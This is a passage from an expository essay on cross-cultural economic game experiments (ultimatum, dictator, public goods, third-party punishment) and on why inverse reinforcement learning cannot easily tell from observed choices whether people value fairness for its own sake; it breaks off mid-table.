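Henrich and a team of anthropologists and economists then compared 15 societies of foragers, herders and small-scale farmers in 12 countries. *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports the results for 564 pairs of players. Each pair played once, anonymously, for at least a day's wages. The average offer in industrialised countries is usually between 40 and 50 per cent. In these societies, it ranged from about 25 per cent to almost 60 per cent, with the highest in Lamalera, an Indonesian whaling village. The table shows seven of the other societies.

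| Society | Country | Average offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aché | Paraguay | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Au | Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Gnau | Papua New Guinea | 38% | 10 of 25 |
| Tsimane | Bolivia | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Hadza | Tanzania | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga | Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Quichua | Ecuador | 25% | 0 of 14 |

Proposers did not usually make the lowest possible offer in any of the 15 societies. *Evolution and the ultimatum game* (2026), a modelling paper that summarises several meta-analyses, also reports that experiments across societies consistently fail to find the selfish outcome. But responders in about half of the 15 societies accepted nearly every offer. Some of these responders had received only generous offers, so their acceptance is weak evidence that they would accept low ones. The Tsimane results are more informative, because almost half of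 their 70 offers were at or below 30 per cent and all were accepted.

The Tsimane shared even when the other player couldn't refuse, giving away 32 per cent on average in dictator games. Hadza dictators gave only 20 per cent, yet Hadza responders refused 9 of the 21 ultimatum offers at or below 20 per cent. The Hadza would therefore seem more concerned with fairness than the Tsimane if we looked only at refusals, but less concerned if we looked only at gifts.

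The Au and Gnau refused offers above half about as often as offers below half. In their villages, anyone who accepts a gift, even an unrequested one, owes the giver something. The giver can demand repayment at an awkward time or in an awkward form, such as political support, and unpaid debts lower a person's standing, so people often turn down very large gifts. A Gnau responder who refuses 7 dollars out of 10 may therefore want to avoid debt and have no dislike of being ahead (Fehr and Schmidt's β). An anonymous proposer could never collect the debt, so the responder seems to be following a rule that serves no purpose in the game.

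Other groups' behaviour in the game also roughly matched how they share in daily life. Successful Aché hunters leave their catch outside the camp for others to find and take no share of the meat themselves, and most Aché proposers offered 40 or 50 per cent. The Hadza share meat too, but largely because they fear gossip and ostracism, and some hunters wait until nightfall to sneak meat into their shelters.

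The researchers did not all run the game the same way, which could explain some of these differences. But Henrich used one procedure with the Machiguenga, the Mapuche of Chile and graduate students in Los Angeles, and average offers still differed, at 26, 34 and 48 per cent. In one Ecuadorian community where the Achuar and the Quichua often intermarry, the Achuar offered 43 per cent and the Quichua 25 per cent. Some samples were very small, though, with only ten pairs among the Kazakhs of Mongolia.

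Two features of the societies accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in their average offers. Offers were higher where people traded more in markets and lived in larger, more complex societies, and where making a living required cooperation beyond the family. The field researchers ranked the societies on these features by standing in a line and swapping places with their neighbours until everyone agreed on the order. These rankings are subjective, and 15 societies is a small sample. Within societies, a person's age, sex, wealth, schooling and paid work mostly did not predict their offers. Tsimane villages closer to the market town weren't more generous either, so if markets affect offers, they probably do so through norms that a whole group shares.

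### Punishment by victims and onlookers

The team's second round tested punishment directly, with 1,762 adults from 15 populations, including Americans in Missouri. In *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, Henrich, McElreath and colleagues (2006) asked responders to state in advance which offers they would refuse. In every population, fewer people refused as offers rose towards 50 per cent, but the share who refused an offer of 10 per cent was below 15 per cent in five populations and above 60 per cent in four.

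In the third-party game, an onlooker received half a day's wages and could spend a fifth of it to take three times the amount spent from the dictator. Two thirds of onlookers did so when the dictator gave nothing. Over 90 per cent did among the Gusii and the Maragoli of Kenya, compared with about 28 per cent among the Hadza and the Tsimane. The Hadza had been among the most willing to refuse low offers in the first round, so they appear to defend themselves much more than they defend strangers.

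Rejection of generous offers was widespread. In 6 of the 14 non-student populations, people became more likely to refuse as offers rose above half. In two of these six, about half or more of the responders would have refused an offer of the entire sum.

In populations where onlookers demanded fairer shares, people also gave more in dictator games. Henrich and colleagues think punishment protects norms of sharing from people who would exploit them, so strong norms survive where people punish. But the correlation doesn't show that punishment came first. People who believe in sharing may be more likely both to give more and to punish.

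These averages also don't show how much people within each population disagree. Differences between populations accounted for about 34 per cent of the variation in the lowest offer that responders would accept, and the rest was among people in the same population. Knowing that someone is Gusii or Tsimane therefore helps to predict her choices, but we would still need to find out what she wants.

### Markets, religion and the size of the community

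*Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich et al., 2010) replaced the subjective ranking of markets with the percentage of their calories that households bought instead of growing, hunting or fishing them. This was 0 among the Hadza and 100 in Missouri and in Accra, the capital of Ghana. For every 20 percentage points, people offered between 2 and 3.4 per cent more of the pot, so a rise from 0 to 100 would go with an increase of between 10 and 17 per cent of the pot.

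Christians and Muslims offered between 6 and 10 per cent more of the pot than people with a tribal religion or none, although the estimate for the dictator game was uncertain. Only about one participant in nine belonged to the second group, so a few communities could strongly influence the result. People in larger communities punished more. In a small community, everyone can refuse to help a known cheat, but reputations spread less well as communities grow, so people may have to rely more on direct punishment.

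Henrich argues that human groups could grow large only after developing norms for dealing fairly with strangers, and that people gradually internalised those norms. On this view, fairness to strangers is learned, yet many adults value it for its own sake. The data can't show whether fairness or trade came first, since people who deal fairly with strangers may also find it easier to trade.

The games may also favour people who are used to markets. Cash and anonymity suggest a market transaction, and the players don't know whether the other person is a relative, a friend or a rival. A forager who gives little money to an anonymous partner may still share meat with his neighbours every week. The experiments compare how people treat anonymous partners when money is involved, which is narrower than how much they value fairness.

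### Students who punish generous players

To compare similar participants across cities, Herrmann and colleagues had 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities play a public goods game in groups of four, for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. Each player had 20 tokens per round, and every token put in the common pot returned 0.4 tokens to each group member. The table gives the average contributions in six of the cities.

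| City | Tokens contributed without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Without punishment, the students in Muscat contributed slightly more than those in Boston, so they weren't less cooperative to begin with. The option to punish nearly doubled contributions in Boston but made no difference in Muscat. Students in every city punished people who had contributed less than they had, with similar severity across cities. The cities differed much more in antisocial punishment, meaning punishment of people who had contributed at least as much as the punisher. Contributions were lower in cities with more antisocial punishment, and in 5 of the 16 cities the option to punish did not reliably raise contributions.

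Revenge probably explains much of the antisocial punishment. Players never learned who had punished them, but a free rider could guess that it was one of the high contributors. Across all the cities, players who had lost more to punishment in one round punished more antisocially in the next. Other players may have disliked looking bad next to generous ones, or may have wanted everyone to contribute the same amount. Punishing people to make contributions equal is also a kind of norm enforcement, though it makes the group poorer.

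Antisocial punishment was stronger in countries where people were more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging, and where courts and police were less reliable. Someone who doesn't expect impartial enforcement may see a fine from another player as an attack rather than a deserved penalty. Each city's sample was about 70 students, so these results are weak evidence about whole nations, but they show that people who all object to free riding can still disagree about whether another player has any right to punish it.

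### Children in seven countries

Adults from different societies have had decades to learn different norms, so researchers have looked for the age at which children's choices begin to diverge. In *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015) tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 with a version of the sweets game from their earlier work. As before, rejecting a division left both children with nothing. In some pairs, the child who decided would get one treat and the other child would get four. In other pairs, the amounts were reversed.

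In all seven countries, children came to reject the smaller share. They started between the ages of 4 and 6 in the United States and Canada, and at about 10 in a Mayan village in Mexico. Only older children in the United States, Canada and Uganda reliably rejected the larger share. The Ugandan schools had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers, who might have passed on their own norms, but Blake and colleagues have no direct evidence that they did.

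Most children therefore seem to develop a dislike of having less, while only some societies seem to encourage a dislike of having more by that age. Neither has to be a concern for fairness. Spite may again be part of why children reject the smaller share, and those who reject the larger one may want to look like good partners. Children who accept the larger share may also start to reject it as adults.

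Bailey House and colleagues published two studies in 2020 that looked at norms more directly. The first, described in ASU News' *A universal human psychological response* (2020), covered third-party punishment among children aged 4 to 14 in six societies. It found that this behaviour develops in similar ways across societies and that social norms influence it. The second, which covered eight societies, found that how adults shared depended on what other members of their society thought was the right choice. Children became more responsive to information about which choice was right in middle childhood, at similar ages across societies, and their sharing began to differ between societies during the same period. Children in different societies seem to become ready to follow norms at about the same age, and then follow the norms of their own society.

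### Stakes, earned money and the chance to take

The same person can also act differently when the game changes. Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts that the size of the pot makes no difference, so a responder who would refuse 2 dollars out of 10 should also refuse 200 out of 1,000. The evidence Henrich and colleagues reviewed in 2005 supported this prediction, and some Americans had refused low shares of a 400-dollar pot.

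Steffen Andersen and colleagues tested much larger sums in villages in north-east India in 2011. Their pots ranged from 20 rupees to 20,000, which was most of a year's wages. Earlier experiments had produced few low offers at high stakes, because proposers didn't dare make them. Andersen and colleagues therefore pointed out to proposers that a responder who only wanted money would accept anything. Low offers became common, and responders refused fewer of them as the pot grew. With 20,000 rupees at stake, only one of 24 responders refused.

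These villagers may have valued fairness for its own sake even if they refused unfair offers only when they had little money to lose. Suppose a woman will give up as much as 200 rupees to avoid accepting an unfair split. She will refuse a fifth of any pot smaller than 1,000 rupees and accept a fifth of any larger one. She may value fairness for its own sake in both cases, just as someone can value a friend's company for its own sake and still not give up a year's income for one evening of it. The experiment does count against a formula in which the amount she will give up grows in proportion to the pot.

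People also treat earned money differently from a windfall. When proposers win their role in a quiz, they offer less and responders accept lower offers. In a 2002 experiment by Todd Cherry, Peter Frykblom and Jason Shogren, dictators had earned the money themselves and not even the experimenter could tell what each of them gave. About 95 per cent gave nothing. In 2008, Robert Oxoby and John Spraggon had the recipients earn the money instead, and many dictators gave them more than half. A norm that people should keep what they have worked for explains both dictator results, while pure selfishness would explain only the first.

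A 2007 experiment by John List raised more serious doubts about dictator games. Each player received 5 dollars, and the dictator received another 5 that he could share with the other player. In this version, 71 per cent of dictators gave something. When List also let them take 1 dollar from the other player, only 35 per cent gave anything, and when they could take all 5 dollars, 10 per cent did. Nicholas Bardsley found the same pattern in Britain in 2008. He concluded that giving in these games may be largely an artefact, because people whose only choice is how much to give will infer that the experimenter expects them to give.

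A norm could also produce this pattern. Giving nothing is the meanest choice when a player can only give, but it seems decent when he could have taken the other player's money. In another version of List's game, both players had worked for their money, and about two thirds of dictators neither gave nor took, although they could have taken everything. They apparently cared about something other than equality or the other player's income. Whichever explanation is right, the 71 per cent is a poor measure of altruism, because the result changes so much when the game adds options that few well-meaning people would use.

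How a game is described can change how people play it. Henrich and colleagues cite experiments in which students contributed less to a common pot when it was described as a joint investment than when it was described as a contribution to a social event, although the payoffs were identical. The Orma, who herd cattle in Kenya, themselves compared the public goods game to the *harambee*, a collection that a community holds to build a school or a road, and they contributed 58 per cent on average. Richer families are supposed to give more to a harambee, and richer Orma gave more in this game. Wealth made no difference in the ultimatum game, which didn't remind them of a harambee.

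### Punishment outside the laboratory

In 2012 the philosopher Francesco Guala accepted that people will pay to punish others in laboratory experiments, but he doubted that this is how societies without police maintain cooperation. He found little sign in the ethnographic record of individuals who take on the burden of punishing wrongdoers by themselves. People in small societies mostly gossip about offenders, mock them, avoid them or move away. They usually agree as a group before doing anything more drastic, which spreads the burden and makes retaliation less likely.

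In a study published in 2021, Kimmo Eriksson and colleagues asked 22,863 people in 57 countries how appropriate it would be to confront, shun or gossip about someone who had broken a norm. In every country, people thought these responses more appropriate when the behaviour was worse. But where people disapproved of physical confrontation and ostracism, they were more accepting of gossip. A society in which few people confront offenders may therefore be enforcing its norms in another way, as the Hadza do through gossip and ostracism.

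Simon Gächter replied to Guala that punishment should be rare wherever it works, because people who expect it will behave. Other defenders of the experiments pointed to societies where punishment is severe. Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd reported in 2011 that the Turkana, herders in Kenya who raid other groups for cattle, fine or beat men who desert on a raid. No state compels them to, and the victims of the desertion are often not relatives. The community discusses the case first, and the deserter's age-mates carry out the beating. The Turkana case shows that punishment can sustain cooperation without a state, but it also supports Guala's point that people seldom punish alone.

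Gächter's reply implies that researchers should stage violations themselves and see who reacts. Loukas Balafoutas and Nikos Nikiforakis did this in 2012 in an Athens metro station, where their actors dropped litter or blocked the side of the escalator that people use for walking. Most passengers did not rebuke the actors, but some did, although they had nothing to gain from a stranger they would never see again. Passengers were less likely to object to the littering, although it broke the better-known norm.

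Two years later, they worked with Bettina Rockenbach in Germany on an experiment in which the actor littered and soon afterwards needed help. Bystanders confronted the actor less often when they could punish by withholding help instead. In a 2016 experiment, a worse violation made people angrier but no more likely to intervene, probably because they feared the offender would retaliate.

An onlooker in a laboratory can punish someone by pressing a button, with no risk of retaliation. Laboratory games are therefore a poor guide to how often people punish in everyday life, but they could be a good way to find out whether people want to. Many passengers on the metro may have wished that somebody would say something but been afraid to do it themselves. An AI that learned only from their behavior would mistake this fear for indifference, while one that learned from laboratory games would overestimate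 how much they would risk to punish someone.

The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby raised a related doubt about the 2006 results. According to The Psychologist, he pointed out that our ancestors lived in small groups where everybody knew one another, so evolution can't have adapted people to punishing anonymously. If so, people who punish in anonymous games are applying feelings that evolved for dealing with acquaintances. Even if this explains why people have those feelings, they could still value fairness for its own sake, just as people enjoy sugar although the taste for it evolved when sugar was scarce.

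### Three explanations for the differences

If members of one group refuse low offers and members of another accept them, the first group may care more about fairness. Or the groups may care equally but disagree about what is fair, or agree about what is fair but have different expectations of other people. Records of choices often fit all three explanations.

In a hypothetical example, two groups play an ultimatum game over 10 dollars. To everyone in both groups, each dollar by which an offer breaks their own group's norm feels like a loss of 3 dollars, and refusing an offer is worth 0. The first group's norm is that a responder should get at least half. In the second group, the proposer may keep as much as he likes, but nobody should accept more than half from a stranger, because that would put them in the stranger's debt.

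| Offer | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 dollars | 3 dollars too low: 2 − 9 = −7, refuse | no breach: 2, accept |
| 8 dollars | no breach: 8, accept | 3 dollars too high: 8 − 9 = −1, refuse |

The two groups make opposite choices both times, although they care equally about following norms. An observer who assumed Fehr and Schmidt's model would attribute the choices to different tastes. The first group's refusal of 2 dollars would imply an α above one third, and the second group's acceptance would imply a lower one. The second group's refusal of 8 dollars would imply a β above 1.33, which is an extreme dislike of being ahead. As dictators, members of the second group would keep everything because their norm allows it, but the observer would expect them to share equally, since a β above one half is enough for that.

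People who share the same norms can still behave differently because they expect different responses. A proposer who is dividing 10 dollars and cares only about money earns 5 by offering half, if he is sure that the responder will accept. If he offers 2, he earns 8 if she accepts and nothing if she refuses, so he will offer half if he thinks the chance of a refusal is above three in eight. A proposer with the same motives who is more confident that she will accept will offer 2. In the 2005 study, many groups' average offers were only slightly above the highest offer that a very cautious proposer might expect responders to refuse. But expectations can't be the only explanation, because dictators in the same project gave money away even though recipients couldn't refuse.

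The researchers drew responders for the Achuar and Quichua proposers at random from both groups, so all the proposers faced the same chance of refusal. Yet one group offered 43 per cent and the other 25. A difference in norms or in concern seems a more likely explanation than different beliefs about the chance of refusal, because the two groups lived in the same community and knew each other well.

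In 2013, Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber separated what people consider appropriate from how much they care about acting appropriately. They asked people to rate how appropriate each choice in a dictator game was, and paid them if their rating matched the most common one, which gave them a reason to report the shared norm instead of their own opinion. In one version, the dictator started with all 10 dollars. In the other, each player started with 5, and the dictator could give or take. Both versions allowed the same final divisions, but people rated taking the other player's 5 dollars as less appropriate than keeping all 10. A separate group who played the game shared more equally in the version with taking. Krupka and Weber could explain behaviour in both versions by assuming that people cared equally about following norms in each, but that the norms differed.

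This supports the second explanation for differences between situations, and the Orma's harambee supports it for differences between cultures. If the Orma were simply more generous when they were richer, wealth should have mattered in both games. The rejection of generous offers is also better explained by a norm about gifts than by an unusually strong dislike of being ahead.

The first explanation is still possible, however. In the six societies that played both games, those with higher ultimatum offers also tended to contribute more in the public goods game, with a correlation of 0.79. Henrich and colleagues think people acquire both general dispositions and rules for particular situations, in proportions that vary from place to place. But with only six societies, the result narrowly missed statistical significance, and a shared expectation that strangers will cooperate could also explain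 the correlation.

To tell the explanations apart for a particular person, researchers would need to ask what she thinks others consider right and what she expects them to do, then observe what she chooses when following the norm costs her money. Most of the cross-cultural experiments recorded only what people chose. The differences between societies are therefore good evidence that people learn how to respond to an unequal split, but much weaker evidence that some peoples care more about fairness than others.

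## What observed choices can and cannot reveal about fairness

To learn a person's values from records of her choices, an AI needs a rule that connects what she wants with what she does. People don't always pick the option they prefer, so the usual rule gives a probability. For a responder in the ultimatum game, it is

P(reject) = 1 / (1 + exp(k × (U_accept − U_reject))).

Here U_accept and U_reject are what the two options are worth to her, and k is her choice precision. She nearly always picks the option worth more when k is large, picks at random when k is 0, and tends to pick the option worth less when k is negative.

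Economists and computer scientists arrived at this rule separately and interpret it differently, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Economists usually assume that a person always picks the best option, and that her choices look random only because an observer can't see everything that matters to her, such as her mood that day. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, an early method from computer science, treats the randomness as mistakes. For a single decision, the formula is the same either way. But an assistant can't tell from k whether its user's choices look random because of mistakes, which it should correct, or because of reasons it can't see, which it should respect.

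### Four explanations for the same refusals

Suppose a responder refuses 73 per cent of the 2-dollar offers she gets from strangers, the same rate as Calvillo and Burgeno's 306 students. Here are four explanations, with illustrative numbers.

| Explanation | Accepting is worth | Refusing is worth | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion (α = 0.5) | 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Taste for punishing unfair intent | 2 | 3 | 1 |
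| Reputation | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Selfish, but chooses badly | 2 | 0 | −0.5 |

In every row, k times the difference between accepting and refusing is −1, so she refuses with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 73 per cent. She may dislike being 6 dollars behind, enjoy punishing a stingy proposer as much as she would enjoy 3 dollars, or expect her refusal to earn her respect worth 3 dollars. Or she may want only money and be bad at getting it. This last explanation requires her to choose nothing over 2 dollars more often than if she chose at random. Ordinary carelessness wouldn't produce that, because a careless person who prefers 2 dollars to nothing still accepts at least half the time.

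More 2-dollar offers from strangers won't help distinguish the four explanations, because all four predict the same refusals. Their predictions differ when the situation changes. The next table covers three changes: a computer divides the money but another person still stands to get the 8 dollars, the game becomes an impunity game, or nobody can find out what the responder did.

| Explanation | Computer makes the offer | Proposer keeps 8 dollars regardless | Nobody is watching |
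|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion | 73% | 5% | 73% |
| Taste for punishing unfair intent | 12% | 12% | 73% |
| Reputation | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Selfish, but chooses badly | 73% | 73% | 73% |

The 5 per cent entry is for the impunity game, where refusing leaves her 8 dollars behind, which is worth −4 to her, while accepting is still worth −1. The 12 per cent entries are cases where she gets nothing by refusing and 2 dollars by accepting. The reputation row assumes that she wants to be known for making mean treatment expensive, so she gains nothing by refusing a computer's offer or by leaving a proposer unharmed. If onlookers admired every refusal, the first two entries in that row would be 73 per cent.

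A learner that starts by giving each explanation a probability of 25 per cent can learn quickly from the right observations. If the responder accepts 2 dollars from a computer, the probability of punishing intent and the probability of reputation each rise to 38 per cent. If she then refuses 2 dollars from a person when nobody can find out, punishing intent rises to 56 per cent and reputation falls to 9 per cent. If she also accepts 2 dollars in the impunity game, punishing intent rises to 63 per cent.

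But suppose she refuses in the impunity game, as a substantial minority of real responders do. The learner now assigns a 59 per cent probability to her being selfish and choosing badly, since this is the only explanation on its list that makes such refusals common. The learner can't infer that she refused out of anger or self-respect, because nobody put that explanation on the list. An assistant that acted on this conclusion would take the money for her and treat doing so as correcting a mistake.

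Real responders as a group don't fit any one row. They accept lower offers from a chance device, reject offers less often in the impunity game but still reject some, and punish a stingy proposer about as often when the experimenter can't find out. Several motives probably drive these choices, in different people or in the same person.

### How much she cares and how reliably she chooses

Even if the motive is known to be inequity aversion, a learner can't infer its strength from responses to 2-dollar offers alone. A responder with α = 0.4 and k = 2.5 refuses 73 per cent of them, and so does one with α = 1 and k = 0.25. The first cares less about the gap but follows her preferences more consistently. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, describes the general problem that multiplying a person's rewards by a constant has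 no observable effect if the noise in her choices grows in proportion.

Offers of other sizes help distinguish the reliable responder from the erratic one, because a dollar of the responder's own money provides a fixed unit. When the offer is 4 dollars, the reliable responder refuses less than once in a thousand times and the erratic one 38 per cent of the time. Other offers also count against the explanation that the responder is selfish but chooses badly. With k at −0.5, such a person would refuse 92 per cent of even splits, whereas the students refused 4 per cent.

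A responder's inconsistency can help an observer. If she refuses every offer of 2 dollars, we learn only that her α is above one third, but if she refuses 73 per cent of them and we know her k, we can calculate α. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, prove a related result about people who are still learning what works for them. They first assume only that the person's average loss, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero. An observer can then work out which action is best for her by predicting that she will repeat her last one, but no method is guaranteed to recover how much better it is. If her choices instead settle into the pattern of the logit formula, their frequencies reveal how much each action is worth to her, up to a constant.

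### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the basic difficulty in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Even if a person always acts optimally and an observer knows everything she would do, her behaviour is optimal under a large set of reward functions. One of them gives zero reward for everything, which makes every action equally good, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible. For our responder, that rule would favour the largest α the learner allows, so it would be a poor way to estimate how much she cares.

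Choices reveal only how much more one option is worth than another. When k is 1, a refusal rate of 73 per cent shows that refusing is worth 1 more than accepting, since log(0.73/0.27) is about 1. To find what each option is worth, economists often assume they know the worth of one of them, but Rawat and Rust warn that this assumption is far from harmless. A learner might set refusing at 0, because both players then get nothing. If refusing is worth 3 to a player who enjoys punishing, the learner will conclude that accepting 2 dollars is worth −1 to her, when it is worth 2, and will attribute the negative value to a dislike of getting less than the other player.

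A further ambiguity concerns whether she values something as an end or a means. Take any function h that assigns a number to each situation s, and change the reward for an action a to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × E[h(next situation)] − h(s).

The person's best course of action stays the same, because the formula subtracts on leaving a situation whatever it added on entering. Suppose that refusing pays a responder nothing at the time, but makes people respect her and later treat her better, which is worth 3 dollars to her. Set γ to 1, and let h be 3 when people respect her and 0 otherwise. The refusal is now worth 3, and the better treatment is worth 3 − 3 = 0. Refusing has changed from an instrumental value to an intrinsic one, but the old and new reward functions predict exactly the same choices as long as refusals lead to respect.

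This is the central difficulty in learning from choices whether people value fairness for its own sake. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the standard theorem that behaviour in one fixed environment identifies the reward function only up to changes of this kind. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theorem to much more general sets of situations and actions, and adds that behaviour does not determine the rewards in situations that never arise.

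Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed that when choices follow the logit pattern, an observer can still recover the reward function, up to a constant, by watching the same person in two sufficiently different environments or under two different values of γ. For the responder, a useful second environment is one where refusing earns no respect. If she still refuses there, the 3 dollars' worth of value comes from the refusal itself.

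Games add a complication, because the situation each player faces depends on what the others do. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that observing players who stick to one fixed pair of strategies may not be enough to recover a reward function, or even a rougher one that predicts how a player would respond to new strategies. If every proposer in a village offers half because everyone expects low offers to be refused, an AI could watch for years without seeing a refusal, and it would have no evidence about how people there would respond to an offer of 2 dollars.

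### Why simplicity doesn't separate values from mistakes

All of these results assume that the person pursues her goals well, or errs in a known way. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It divides a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all her reasoning and biases. The observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and must infer both R and p from it. The paper's first theorem is that any reward function fits any behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. A responder who refuses 2 dollars could therefore want anything, if her reasoning and biases lead her from that goal to a refusal.

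Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and show that this favours absurd ones. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour. Once a program can do that, a few more lines turn it into one of these:

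- She wants nothing and just behaves as she does.
- She wants exactly what she does at every moment, so she never makes a mistake.
- She wants the opposite of what she does at every moment, so she always fails.

A reasonable explanation takes more lines, because it must also say which of her actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. For example, people's willingness to pay for goods shifts when they have just seen an irrelevant number, and this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of someone's biases would need thousands of such details. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are among the simplest, but they only argue informally that the reasonable one is not. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either.

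The reasonable explanation also has a mirror image of almost the same length. If we replace every U in the choice formula with −U, and k = 1 with k = −1, the minus signs cancel and the predictions stay the same for every offer in every game. In the mirror image, the responder wants to be poor and cheated but keeps choosing against her own wishes. No experiment on choices could rule out this explanation, although varied offers could rule out the one in which a selfish person chooses badly.

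Nobody would believe the mirror image, because people already assume that others get what they want more often than chance would allow. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, which an observer has to make because it can't be deduced from the evidence. Assuming that k is positive is enough to exclude the mirror image, but it helps much less with the disputed cases. For example, Carlsmith's punishers felt worse for punishing. Whether they made a mistake or acted on a principle depends on what we assume punishment is for, and what an AI would learn from them depends on the same assumption.

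### What helps

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof that a bigger record may not help. Suppose two possible worlds would produce exactly the same record, but the right action is different in each. A procedure that sees only the record must behave the same way in both. Its chances of picking the right action in the two worlds can't add up to more than 1, so in at least one world it is wrong at least half the time. An assistant faces this problem if it has seen its user refuse a thousand offers, all from people, and must now decide for her whether to accept 2 dollars from a computer. It should probably refuse if she turned down the earlier offers because she dislikes the gap between the shares, but accept if she did so to punish mean proposers.

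According to the same paper, an observer can get around this result by intervening, by getting reliable statements of preference, or by having good grounds to rule out some of the possible worlds. Intervening means changing one feature of the situation and watching what she does, as in the table of predictions above. Experimenters can do this easily, but an assistant in someone's daily life mostly can't, and it would be odd for it to stage stingy offers to see how its user reacts.

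The assistant could instead ask her about her motives, but people's stated motives can be a poor guide to what they do, as with Crockett's secret punishers. It would be better to ask her what the assistant should do if a computer proposed an 8–2 split. She can answer that without explaining her own motives, although she gives up no money by answering, and her answer may differ from what she would really do.

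A proposer may offer half only because she fears a refusal, so it also helps to ask what she expects. Castillo, Cross and Freer cite work by the economist Charles Manski showing that observers can't separate how players decide from what they believe. *Inferring decision processes from economic experiments* studies games of proposal and response without assuming that players have accurate expectations. The method can't determine exactly how many players are of each type, but it gives an upper and lower limit, which may be all a researcher needs.

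Response times are further evidence, since people tend to decide faster when one option is much better than the other. *Time will tell* (2018) shows that response times can reveal which option a person prefers without assumptions about the noise in her choices, assumptions that nobody can check from choices alone. Response times would therefore help distinguish a responder who cares a lot but chooses erratically from one who cares a little and chooses reliably. They wouldn't show why either responder cares, and a fast refusal could also come from anger.

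In principle, an observer could tell what a person wanted by looking at the steps in their brain that led to a choice. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand and matches Bob's bet. She may want the money and, judging by her cards, think she will almost certainly win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and, judging by his confident betting, think she will probably lose. Her action is the same either way, but the steps that led to it differ. To learn her motive from those steps, we would have to know what each one meant, and for the human brain we mostly don't. The same problem makes it hard to infer a motive from activity in the caudate.

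People may sometimes have no preference between two options. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that when a choice is hard because the values involved can't be weighed on one scale, behaviour doesn't reveal a preference. A responder torn between 2 dollars and her self-respect might refuse the offer 73 per cent of the time without having a settled preference, and the logit formula would still produce an α for her.

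These difficulties matter less when an AI only has to act in circumstances like those it has seen. Rawat and Rust describe a system that learned route preferences from 110 million trips on Google Maps and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent, without needing to know why people avoid hills. Similarly, all four explanations predict the same response to the next 2-dollar offer from a stranger with others watching, so an assistant can act on any of them. When their predictions differ, it should be careful and preferably ask. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that it will never be realistic to remove all the ambiguity, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

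### How people read each other's motives

An obvious objection to the theorems is that people infer motives from a few actions every day. A friend who saw the responder turn down 2 dollars would probably have a good idea why, without seeing her play an impunity game. If people can do this, the theorems seem to rule out too much.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorems apply to people as well, so people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. The friend assumes that the responder likes money, resents insults and isn't trying to be poor. The theorems therefore show that an AI needs somebody to supply similar assumptions before it can learn values, not that it can't learn them.

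Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, studied how people make such inferences. Participants played dictator games in which one person chose between two pairs of payoffs, with each payoff between 1 and 5, and another predicted the choice. Roughly like the learner in the four-explanation example, the predictors started with expectations about how much the other player cared about each person's payoff and about being ahead or behind, and revised those expectations after every choice. A model of this kind outperformed more than 15,000 models in which people sort each other into types when matching the participants' predictions.

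But the predictors started with some wrong expectations. They thought others would mind being behind more than being ahead, as Fehr and Schmidt also assumed, but the choosers minded being ahead more. People's assumptions are good enough to start from because observing more choices can correct them. An AI that adopted the same assumptions and acted after a single observation would make the same mistake.

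*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) is more optimistic about what an AI could infer. It argues that human values are connected as means and ends, so an AI that knows some of a person's values can infer others it has never seen her act on. For example, someone who wants to stay healthy will probably value a flu vaccination. This kind of inference should work well for fairness as a means, since a person who wants a good reputation will want to be seen to share. It is less useful for finding out whether she also values fairness as an end, because an end doesn't follow from her other goals.

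People's shared assumptions also have limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. If a neighbour refused a large gift, a Gnau villager would think of the debt that comes with accepting it, while a visitor from Boston might think the neighbour disliked having more than others.

### Mistaking a norm for a value

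An AI whose model has no place for norms makes the visitor's mistake, and the choice formula shows how large that mistake can be. Suppose people in two towns care equally about local custom, so that each dollar an offer falls below the customary amount feels like losing 1 dollar. Custom entitles a responder to 5 dollars out of 10 in the first town and to 3 in the second. Everyone has a k of 1.

| | First town | Second town |
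|---|---|---|
| Customary share | 5 dollars | 3 dollars |
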